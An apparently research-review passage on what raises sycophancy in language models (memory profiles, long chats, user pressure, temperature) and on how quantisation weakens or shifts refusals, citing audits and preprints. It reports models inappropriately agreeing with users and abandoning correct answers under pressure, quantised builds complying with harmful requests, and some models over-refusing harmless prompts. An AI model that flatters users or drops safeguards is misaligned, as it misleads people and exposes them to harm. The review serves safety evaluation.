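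Each model answered without any context and with three kinds of context:

- a student's real conversation
- a memory profile, which summarised what that conversation revealed about the student and came with an instruction to personalise the reply
- a synthetic conversation of the same length as the real one, made up of unrelated exchanges about facts and writing tasks

The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the change in percentage points when the model had a real conversation or a profile.

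| Model | No context | Real conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

A profile is shorter than the conversation it summarises, so length cannot explain why profiles had a larger effect than the real conversations in three of the models. Part of that effect may come from the instruction to personalise, which accompanied only the profiles. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it writes poor profiles.

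The changes in the table are coefficients from a linear regression:

y = β₁·context + β₂·context·understanding + β₃·context·man + β₄·context·liberal + β₅·context·man·liberal + scenario effect + error

Here y is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 otherwise, and "context" is 1 if the model had context. "Understanding" is the student's rating, from −2 to 2, of how well the model had guessed their personality. The table gives β₁. Because the equation has separate terms for men and liberals, β₁ strictly describes only the eight students who were neither. Jain and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups, so the average effect may be similar, but 38 people are too few to rule out sizeable differences.

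The test of mirroring covered ten political topics and two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. For each topic, a student read two explanations by a model, one written with the student's conversation as context and one without. The student rated how closely each matched their political views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the conversation did not significantly change the average rating. But a very accurate guess by the model about the student's politics was associated with a higher rating than no guess, by 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A model can only mirror views that it can infer, whereas agreement in the advice test did not depend on how well the model understood the student.

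Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of cases, although the average ratings were nearly the same. Some of these differences probably come from random sampling. The prompt asked for one policy on a broad topic, and at the temperatures used (0.5 for Claude and 1 for GPT-4.1 Mini), a model may choose a different policy each time. Comparing two explanations that the same model wrote without context would have shown how much of the difference came from sampling.

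### Profiles and long conversations

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the effect of a profile from that of a long conversation. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which makes two of the 14 models they tested. They measured inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count against it. Their test has 3,298 messages, each tailored to an invented persona and designed to get the model to agree. A judge with reference notes on every claim matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 replies.

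Before each message, the model received a one-paragraph profile of the persona, a 32,000-token conversation, both or neither. Some conversations involved a persona, while the analytical conversation consisted of unrelated questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding. The table shows how much inappropriate agreement changed on average compared with the message alone.

| Text before the message | Change (percentage points) |
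|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then the persona's conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then analytical conversation | +2.42 |
| Conversation involving a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Analytical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

A profile of a different persona made little difference, so reading a description of a person is not enough to make models more agreeable. But even a conversation with a different persona raised agreement slightly, which suggests that a personal tone has some effect of its own.

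The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Much of this spread could come from differences in the models' rates without any context, which ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. If a model has the same decision margin between agreeing and correcting on every claim, and a profile shifts that margin by one logit towards agreement at T = 1, a rate of 0.18% rises to 0.49% (0.3 points), while a rate of 47.88% rises to 71.4% (23.5 points). Two models whose logits shift by similar amounts can therefore show very different increases in the published rates.

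The profile mattered less when 32,000 tokens separated it from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the distance weakens the profile's effect, or that a conversation with the same persona makes the profile redundant. Redundancy cannot fully explain the drop, because the analytical conversation revealed nothing about the persona and still cut the profile's contribution from 6.97 points to 3.87. Many software tools place a stored profile at the start of the input, so its influence may fade as a chat gets longer.

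Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies, and adding a profile raised its agreement by 45 points in the students' experiment but by at most 21.4 in this one. One task has the model judge the user's conduct, while the other scores its response to a specific claim. The students' profiles also came with an instruction to personalise. Neither number can be used to predict the effect of a commercial chatbot's memory. Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory system because companies do not offer theirs through the programming interface, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test with synthetic personas.

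Models also agreed inappropriately more often when the user seemed less open to disagreement. Without a profile, the 14 models did so for 34.2% of the messages that signalled little openness, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. This 20-point gap is almost three times the average effect of a profile. The average effect of a profile did not depend on how consequential the claim was.

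The user's mood can have a similar influence. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent evaluations of Reddit posts with the replies they wrote to the user. Models hedged more in their replies when the input conveyed the user's emotional state, often most when that state was negative. They tended to hedge and express sympathy when they disagreed, and to sound more certain when they agreed. A yes-or-no label for whether the model objected misses this, because a softened objection still counts as an objection even if the user overlooks it.

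Warmth and agreement do not always rise together. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. They found that personalisation increased the models' emotional alignment with the user, but its effect on their intellectual independence depended on the model's role.

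### Does length matter on its own?

The two experiments with neutral text had opposite results. In the students' study, the synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, although they contained nothing about the user. In the first two models, the real conversations raised it by about the same amount. In the study of 14 models, the analytical conversation lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points on average.

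Some of the neutral texts may have been less neutral than others. Jain and colleagues took theirs from UltraChat, a collection of exchanges generated with ChatGPT in which an assistant fulfils one request after another. A long run of such exchanges might make a model more likely to go along with the next request, while questions and answers about mathematics and code might make it more likely to check claims. Some models may also have shown increases despite the average of −1.45.

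Neither study shows how sycophancy changes as the context gets longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only one context length besides zero. The students' conversations ranged from 4,379 to 116,129 tokens, but the regression accounts only for whether a model had context, not how much. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the real ones. Jain and colleagues excluded those conversations, so the model's increases of 15 and 25 points apply only to the inputs it could handle.

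Karan Prasad's *The Behavioral Ratchet* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports 80,433 trials with six models. According to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale*, context length reliably affected sycophancy only in models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token). Whether the added turns leaned towards agreeing with the user or correcting them mattered considerably more than length.

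If the size limit is real, it affects most people who run a model on their own graphics card, since models with 7 to 14 billion weights fall below it. Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion weights per token and reacted most strongly to the synthetic conversations, which fits the pattern. But testing six models can only show that the limit lies between two of the tested sizes, and models of different sizes usually differ in their training too. The sizes of the GPT and Gemini models are not public, so their results can't be used to test the limit.

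*Prompt Design at Scale* varied context length directly, but with a document instead of a conversation. A program generated facts about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and wrote them out as markdown, plain text, prose and tables. Five models read between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this and then answered questions, some of which contained a false figure. One question, for example, was whether it was right that a certain star was 500 thousand kilometres wide, when the text gave 412 thousand.

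The models almost never agreed with the false figure, producing 19 sycophantic replies in the whole experiment. The highest rate for any combination of model, length and format was 8.3% (five of 60 replies), from Qwen 35B with 128,000 tokens of markdown. Those 60 replies came from 20 questions asked three times each, so the five may concern only two questions.

This result is weaker at the longest inputs, where refusals were common. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's refusals left only about 25 of 240 replies that could have been sycophantic. Refusals also weaken the finding that no model fabricated an answer in 5,760 attempts, because declining to answer counted as correct. The questions were also an easy test of sycophancy, because "Is that right?" invites a correction and the model knew nothing about the user. The experiment suggests that a long document does not by itself make a model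 accept a wrong number, but it did not test a long, friendly chat.

Format had a larger effect on recall than on sycophancy. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled at least 98% of the facts in every format. At 128,000, Claude Haiku recalled 38.3% from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other formats. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with plain text at 512,000 tokens, recalling 86.7% from it and 66.7% from markdown or prose. About three quarters of its failures with markdown were statements that it had too little information, so part of the gap reflects caution rather than poor reading. No format was best for every model, so a user who cares about recall needs to test formats on the model they plan to use.

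### Long reasoning

Reasoning models add to their own context by writing intermediate text, which they read before they answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the length of this text is linked to sycophancy in five models that reason about images. The models answered questions about clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. When a model answered correctly, the researchers asked the question again with a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

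The length of the reasoning did not predict whether a model adopted the wrong answer. The correlations were weak, positive in some models and negative in others. This does not rule out an effect, because the researchers measured the length but did not control it. Hard questions may lead to both longer reasoning and answers that a model gives up more easily, which could hide a benefit of longer reasoning.

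The form of the user's message had a much clearer effect. When the user simply stated the wrong answer, the models adopted it 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 24.0% when the user expressed strong conviction. Islam and colleagues found the same contrast with other wordings of the plain statement, but they could not reliably distinguish the effect of conviction from that of the other mild forms of pressure.

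The content of the reasoning also mattered. In a further test, Islam and colleagues used questions where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the pressure, kept the user's message and asked for a final answer. This restored the right answer in 79.2% of the mathematical cases but only 31.4% of the pathology cases. A mathematical answer usually follows from a derivation, while a yes-or-no judgement about a slide depends more on how the model interprets the image.

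An earlier exchange can make a model more or less likely to give in to pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in 40% of the time when the pressure came with the question, and 51% of the time when it came in a second turn, after the model had already answered correctly. For Grok 4.2, the rate fell from 37% to 11%.

Random sampling may explain some of these changed answers, because Islam and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly once. The pathology questions have yes-or-no answers, so every random change would match the user's wrong answer and count as sycophancy. Randomness cannot explain the large differences between kinds of pressure, but it may inflate all the sycophancy rates.

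### Where the tendency comes from

The choice of model matters more than any of these additions to the input, since the 14 models' rates without context were almost 48 points apart. Training presumably accounts for most of that difference. Developers train models to produce replies that people prefer, and a common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer flattery. In the three collections of human preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. However, the margin was often largest where the user was right, which weakens that explanation.

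The judge that scores replies during training can also make a model more flattering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained some copies of Llama 3.2 3B with scoring instructions that favoured a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and others with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to show an effect, and 20 random values moved agreement in both directions. The result therefore shows how training can produce sycophancy, but not how much of it arises this way.

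### Temperature and quantisation

Training sets the decision margin between agreeing with a false claim and correcting it. Temperature and rounding act on that margin as they do on refusals, and again, the margins are hard to infer from a published rate. For example, two models could each agree with 30% of false claims at T = 1. For every claim, Model A slightly favours correction, by 0.85 logits. Model B favours agreeing with 30 claims in 100 and correcting the other 70, each by 6 logits.

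| Share of false claims accepted | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (narrow margins) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Model B (wide margins) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 32% |

Model A would seem to lose its sycophancy entirely under greedy decoding (T = 0), while Model B would hardly change. A third model that leaned slightly towards agreeing would become more sycophantic at T = 0, because it would then agree every time. The margin alone therefore doesn't give a general rule about temperature. The studies above don't establish one either, because Jain and colleagues ran each model at a single temperature and *Prompt Design at Scale* used the providers' defaults.

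As with refusals, rounding error from quantisation should flip some answers in both directions when the model only narrowly favours agreeing or disagreeing with a claim. In a model that is rarely sycophantic, this should slightly raise the rate of sycophancy. Only testing a particular 4-bit build can show whether it agrees with users more often than this effect would predict.

Prasad's trials suggest that a model that has agreed with the user earlier in a chat is more likely to agree again later. If so, one agreeable reply sampled by chance at a high temperature could make the model more compliant for the rest of a long conversation. Tests that score a single reply would miss this.

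A suitable experiment would ask each factual question in three ways: neutrally as a control, with the user stating a wrong belief, and with the user stating the right one. Suppose that at T = 0 a model gives the wrong answer the user would suggest to 4% of neutral questions and 19% of questions with the wrong belief, and that at T = 1 these rates are 10% and 25%. The rate with the wrong belief rises by six points, but the user's statement adds 15 points at both temperatures. The version with the right belief would show whether a setting makes the model more agreeable in general or only less accurate.

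The experimenter would run these questions at T = 0, 0.7 and 1 on 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit builds, all made by the same method and run in the same framework. Each combination would be tested with no context, a short neutral text, a long neutral text and a profile of the user. Using one model with about 8 billion weights and another with more than 24 billion active weights would also test Prasad's threshold. With open weights, the experimenter could record the logits of the competing answers and check whether narrow margins predict the flips. Detecting a rise from 20% to 23% would take about 2,900 questions per setting if each setting had its own questions, and fewer if all settings shared them. At temperatures above zero, each question would need several sampled answers. A few complete conversations would show whether early agreement builds up.

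## Does quantisation weaken refusals?

At 8 bits, quantisation usually changes a model's refusal rate by only a few percentage points. At 4 bits, the effect depends on the model and the quantisation method. Some quantised models refuse harmful requests as often as the original, while others lose more than half of their refusals. Larger losses are common at 2 bits, but some of the lost refusals are replaced by gibberish rather than harmful answers.

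An early study, Hong and colleagues' *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. It found moderate quantisation largely harmless, according to Abbas, Zia and Windridge's *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that the same study showed compression can strengthen a model's refusals as well as weaken them. Later studies of other methods and newer models found much larger losses in some builds.

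### An audit of 51 versions

Kadadekar's June 2026 audit compares the most formats, across six models: Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Chimeraforge's *technical report 142*, from the same project, lists 40 versions in the GGUF series, including unquantised ones, and 11 in 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ.

Every version went through two sets of tests with the same decoding settings. The quality tests had 735 prompts, which asked for summaries, answers, code, stories and classifications. BERTScore compared the meaning of each reply with a reference answer, ROUGE-L measured how many words the two shared in the same order, and a third score measured coherence. The safety tests had 468 prompts, including plain harmful requests from AdvBench, prompts designed to get around refusals, TruthfulQA questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ questions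 that test for social stereotypes.

Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality is no more than 2 points below the reference but its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. The reference is the 16-bit model or, if there was none, the most precise build. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points. The table shows the changes in points.

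| Model | Format | BERTScore | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (near miss) | −2.12 | −11.36 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
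| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are hidden dangers. The other four are all Qwen2.5 models. Quality collapsed along with safety in the two builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* reports that their BERTScore fell by 13 to 14 points, which a quality check would have caught. The two builds of Qwen2.5-7B did not meet the rule for hidden dangers.

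The next table covers all 45 quantised builds. The last column gives the largest rise or fall in refusal rate, as measured by the judge, Gemma 3 12B. "Rejected" is the number of builds that failed the audit's combined safety checks.

| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in judged refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
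| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

The published percentages are consistent with 220 harmful prompts per build. If so, the largest change for Q4_K_M, 2.73 points, is a net difference of six replies. Kadadekar does not report how many individual replies flipped, so more than six may have changed. Because one Q4_K_M build failed the combined checks, he treats Q5_K_M as the coarsest format that needs no special caution, though he would still require a safety review before approving it.

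The two tables measure refusals differently. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, also from this project, calculates the refusal rate by searching for about 15 stock phrases, and the losses in the first table appear to come from that search. By the judge's labels, the largest change in any GPTQ build was 51.36 points, compared with a loss of 68.18 in the first table. No Q3_K_S build changed by as much as 10 points by those labels, so the one in the first table would not be classified as a hidden danger. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, the search and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Even so, labelling errors are unlikely to explain changes of more than 50 points by the judge's labels in both AWQ and GPTQ. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled the replies, all ten builds in the first table kept their classification.

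Rounding may not be the only cause of the gap between Q4_K_M and the other 4-bit formats. Q4_K_M stores almost 5 bits per weight, and its builds ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in two other programs. A gain of more than 8 points in BERTScore would be a strange result of rounding alone, so something else may have changed for Llama-3.2-1B, such as the prompt format or reply length.

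The audit included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it cannot show whether a build became more compliant in general. The judge also had to label every reply, even gibberish, as either a refusal or compliance, which matters most for the two Qwen2.5-1.5B builds, whose text had deteriorated.

### Why a quality check misses the problem

Kadadekar tested whether quality predicts safety by correlating each quality score with each safety score across the builds of each model. This gave 36 pairings, counting raw scores and changes from the reference separately. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For example, BERTScore correlated positively with the refusal rate in three models and negatively in the other three.

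The signs differ because a correlation across eight or nine builds depends heavily on the extreme ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AWQ and GPTQ builds scored higher on quality but refused far less, which lowers the correlation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same two formats reduced both scores, which raises it. The scores need not move together, since a model can still write a good summary after rounding has changed its borderline decisions on harmful requests.

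The six models split between positive and negative correlations in all 36 pairings, which would be unsurprising if quality and safety were unrelated. Each correlation would then be positive or negative at random, and all six models would agree in only about one pairing in 32. Many of the pairings are also near duplicates, because subtracting the same reference value from every build does not change a correlation. The result is therefore good evidence that quality and safety have no dependable link, but weak evidence that they conflict in any particular model.

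Quality scores do not reliably predict refusal rates, which is reason enough not to approve a build on quality alone. A check that accepted any build within 2 points of the original's quality score would have passed nine builds whose refusal rates had fallen by 12 to 68 points. Pooling results across models can hide this problem. If models that write well also tend to refuse more, the pooled data will show a positive correlation between quality and refusals even when quantisation moves the two scores in opposite directions within each model.

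The correlations between quality and truthfulness also changed sign between models. Kadadekar gives no TruthfulQA scores for individual builds, so the audit cannot show which formats make a model less truthful. The labels are also less reliable for this test. The two judges agreed on 73.8% of the TruthfulQA replies, compared with 91.1% of replies to plain harmful requests and 98.0% of replies to the stereotype questions.

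All of these builds lost their refusals by accident, but people can also deliberately prepare a model that becomes unsafe only after quantisation.

### How refusals open

Kadadekar noticed that quantised builds whose refusal rates fell sharply also gave longer refusals, with more varied openings, when they did refuse. An unquantised model tends to open most refusals with the same few words.

He turned this into a screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which combines changes in four features: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals, the overall variety of openings (their entropy), and the average length of a refusal. The formula is

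RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of the change in one feature, rescaled so that the smallest change among the builds is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly that feature correlates with the loss of refusals. Scores below 0.10 count as low risk and those of 0.40 or more as high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43, in the high-risk range. Its share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the number of different openings per 100 refusals rose by 40.5, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

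The screen put 23 of the 45 quantised builds in the low-risk group and flagged all ten builds in the first table. With only ten such builds, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. The change in the number of different openings per refusal would alone have caught nine of the ten. Simple probes of the models' internal activity did not separate the dangerous builds from the others.

Kadadekar chose the features and cut-offs using the same 45 builds, so the perfect score may not carry over to other models. He refitted the weights 45 times, leaving out a different build each time, and the screen still flagged all ten. But this does not test the choice of features or cut-offs. The phrase search may also account for part of the pattern, because it misses refusals with unusual openings. A build that only reworded its refusals would appear to refuse less often and to open its refusals in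 more varied ways.

The screen also saves little work, because it requires the model's replies to harmful requests, and someone who has those can measure the refusal rate directly.

### Llama-3.2-1B with another 4-bit method

Storing Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits does not by itself destroy its refusals. The model had the largest losses in Kadadekar's audit, but it hardly changed when Abbas and colleagues tested it at 4 bits with a different method, NF4. NF4 needs no calibration data and spaces its 16 levels more closely near zero, where most weights lie. The 4-bit model's refusal rate on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests was only 0.4 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model's, and 0.8% of the labels flipped.

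Abbas and colleagues used greedy decoding to test eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. They also measured over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, many of which sound dangerous. The table shows the percentage-point change from 16 bits to NF4 and the share of harmful requests that flipped.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Flipped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
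| SmolLM2-135M | −4.0 | 4.4% | not significant |
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 | 11.0% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | 5.2% | +22.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −6.2 | 17.7% | not significant |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +1.2 | 2.7% | not significant |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | 0.8% | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | 0.8% | −15.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −18.5 | 28.1% | not significant |

Refusals of harmful requests fell significantly in four models (three SmolLM2 models and Gemma-3-1B) and did not rise significantly in any. In Gemma-3-1B, roughly 12% of requests flipped from refusal to compliance and 6% flipped the other way, for a net fall in refusals of 6.2 points.

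Tests on harmless requests reveal changes in refusals that tests on harmful ones miss. With NF4, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused nearly as many harmful requests as the 99.8% it refused at 16 bits, but far fewer harmless ones. It probably favoured refusing the plainly harmful requests by too wide a margin for rounding to change the outcome, while many of the harmless prompts were close calls. Qwen2.5-0.5B instead became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, with almost no gain in safety.

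A drop in detected refusals can overstate the rise in harmful answers. Across the eight models, a phrase search found 4.7 points fewer refusals with NF4. Abbas and colleagues had two people label 100 replies and used the results to correct the automatic labels. They estimated that harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. Of the remaining drop, 1.0 point came from replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help, and 1.1 points came from refusals that the search missed. This breakdown assumes that the automatic labels err in the same way at both precisions, which 100 replies are too few to verify.

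The 8-bit tests used LLM.int8(), which rounds both the weights and most of the signals between layers. Only SmolLM2-1.7B changed significantly. It refused about 10 percentage points more harmful requests than at 16 bits, although it had become much less cautious at 4 bits.

### Which methods hold up at 4 and 2 bits?

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared more advanced quantisation methods in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*. The first version covers ten quantised builds of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and a later version extends the study to 66 quantised variants.

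The first version tested three methods besides AWQ. QUIK rounds most weights but leaves the most important ones at higher precision. AQLM and QUIP# use vector quantisation, which replaces a small group of weights with the closest pattern from a stored list. This helps most at very low precision. At 2 bits per weight, ordinary rounding allows each weight only four values, while vector quantisation can use the 16 bits of an eight-weight group to choose from 65,536 patterns.

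Existing safety questions seemed too easy or ambiguous to distinguish the builds, so Kharinaev and colleagues assembled a harder set. They took questions from an earlier collection, had GPT-4o estimate ten times for each question how likely a model would be to decline it, and dropped questions whose average estimate was below 50%. After a manual check, 1,067 questions remained. Gemma 2 27B labelled the replies, and its labels matched human labels 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of safe replies, counting both refusals and harmless answers as safe.

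| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.06 | 84.82 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.50 | 83.13 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.25 | 76.38 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.44 | 79.48 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.03 | 77.88 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.25 | 70.10 |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama-3.1-8B and the least safe for Mistral-7B. AWQ lowered Mistral-7B's safety score by only 1.7 points, whereas refusals fell by 16 points in Kadadekar's AWQ build of the same model, although a reply can be safe without being a refusal. At 2 bits, AQLM was safer than QUIP# on both models. On Llama-3.1-8B, 2-bit AQLM was also safer than 4-bit QUIP#, so a build with more bits is not always safer.

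Tests of 66 variants in the later version confirmed that no method is consistently the safest across models, precisions and benchmarks. QUIK and AWQ worked best at 4 bits, and AQLM was among the best at 2 bits. The later version also tested QLoRA and the straight-through estimator, which train the model further to cope with rounding. These did particularly badly, and some of the resulting models were less safe than models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. The extra training may have overwritten earlier safety training, much as further training on harmless questions weakened refusals in Fraser and colleagues' experiments.

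Five linguists also labelled replies from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate "error" label for gibberish and repetition. The 4-bit QUIK version's results were almost the same as the original's. With 2-bit QUIP#, safe replies fell from 90.59% to 78.81%, while unsafe replies rose from 7.36% to 13.45% and errors from 0.69% to 6.28%. Errors therefore accounted for nearly half of the drop in safe replies. A test that counted every reply without a refusal phrase as compliance would have roughly doubled the apparent increase in unsafe replies.

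Multiple-choice safety tests are a poor substitute for reading a model's replies. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed scored 73.9% on one such test, SafetyBench, the same as the original. On the harder set of open questions, only 63.26% of the copy's replies were safe. None of the four benchmarks in the first version measured over-refusal.

### Larger models at 2 and 3 bits

Someone with limited memory often has to choose between a small model at 4 or 8 bits and a larger one at 2 or 3. Evidence about refusals in the larger model is scarce. Kharinaev and colleagues list two 2024 studies that tested models with 70 billion weights or more at 2 and 3 bits, but both used multiple-choice questions. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a test of GGUF builds in which failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. That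 test measured resistance to deliberate manipulation, so its results may not apply to plain requests.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests larger models at low precision, but it quantises the stored keys and values instead of the weights. With a 3-bit cache, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.1% to 97.3% for Mistral-Small-24B and rose from 72.7% to 77.5% for Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights. Three smaller models stayed within four points of their original rates, while DeepSeek-7B fell from 93.8% to 47.7%. With a 2-bit cache, the rate fell to 6.5% for Mixtral-8x7B and 8.1% for Gemma-2-9B. Models may no longer write coherent text at 2 bits, so these figures do not show how often they would give useful help with a harmful request.

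With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of the 520 test requests, the same share as with the full-precision cache. But it complied with 10.6% of the requests it had previously refused, or about 40. About 40 others must therefore have flipped from compliance to refusal, so quantisation changed the outcome for about 15% of all requests.

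## Why do studies of quantisation and refusal disagree?

Two studies from 2026 tested 4-bit AWQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B and got very different results. In Kadadekar's audit, the build's refusal rate on harmful requests was 22.7 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model's. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a November preprint by Ege Kaya of the University of British Columbia, the AWQ build's rate of compliance with harmful requests was 1.0 point higher than the original model's, well within the margin of error (−3.0 to +4.8). The GPTQ builds moved in opposite directions. Refusals fell by 20.9 points in Kadadekar's audit, while compliance fell by 5.2 points in Kaya's study.

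Differences between the quantised copies could explain the conflict. Kadadekar and Kaya each made their own, and Kaya used mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers, with its default calibration text. AWQ copies made with different software or calibration text contain different rounding errors.

The prompts also differed. Kadadekar measured refusals on plain requests from AdvBench. Kaya tested the AWQ build on 400 less direct requests from WildJailbreak, 45% of which the 16-bit model already fulfilled. Changing the prompts can greatly alter the apparent effect of rounding. Khan and Tiwari (2026) found this in *Sirius-Tiamat* with Laya, a small model that picks one of several named options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training, but 21.4% on public exam questions. Only 4% of the familiar questions had a decision margin below 1, compared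 with 59% of the exam questions.

The studies may also disagree because they score refusals differently. Kadadekar's figure appears to come from a phrase search, which misses refusals in unusual words, whereas Kaya had a judge, Qwen2.5-14B, decide whether the content of each reply did what the user asked. According to Chimeraforge's technical report 142, phrase search and judge differed by more than 20 points in 23 of the audit's 51 versions.

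Different inference software is a less likely cause. Kaya ran the 16-bit models in two programs and found no significant difference in compliance. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested two models that choose between options. The share of decisions that changed was at least five percentage points higher with two 4-bit formats than with any restart or change of inference engine or batch. Testing both AWQ builds on both lists of prompts with both scoring methods would settle the matter, but neither study did this.

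### Kaya's two shifts

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build used round-to-nearest quantisation with groups of 64 weights, which takes 4.5 bits per weight. Every build answered the same prompts under greedy decoding, so Kaya could compare their replies prompt by prompt. For 562 harmful requests, Kaya supplied the opening of the reply and the model continued it. For the 400 WildJailbreak prompts, the model wrote the whole reply.

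An 8-bit build of each model showed how much the labels change when the weights barely change. The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Yet when Kaya supplied the opening, only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the originals word for word, and the label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. The net shifts were between −1.2 and +0.7 points, and none were significant. About twice as many labels changed in the 4-bit builds, which is close to the number that change when the same 16-bit model answers twice with random sampling. A study that reported only how many labels changed would therefore find an effect in every build.

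Net shifts are more informative. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful compliance from 16-bit to 4-bit precision, based on the judge's labels.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model opens the reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 point shifts were significant. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests at 4 bits and 18.0% at 16 bits. Kaya also labelled 151 of the 562 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build wrote each reply, and estimated a much larger shift of +19.4 points.

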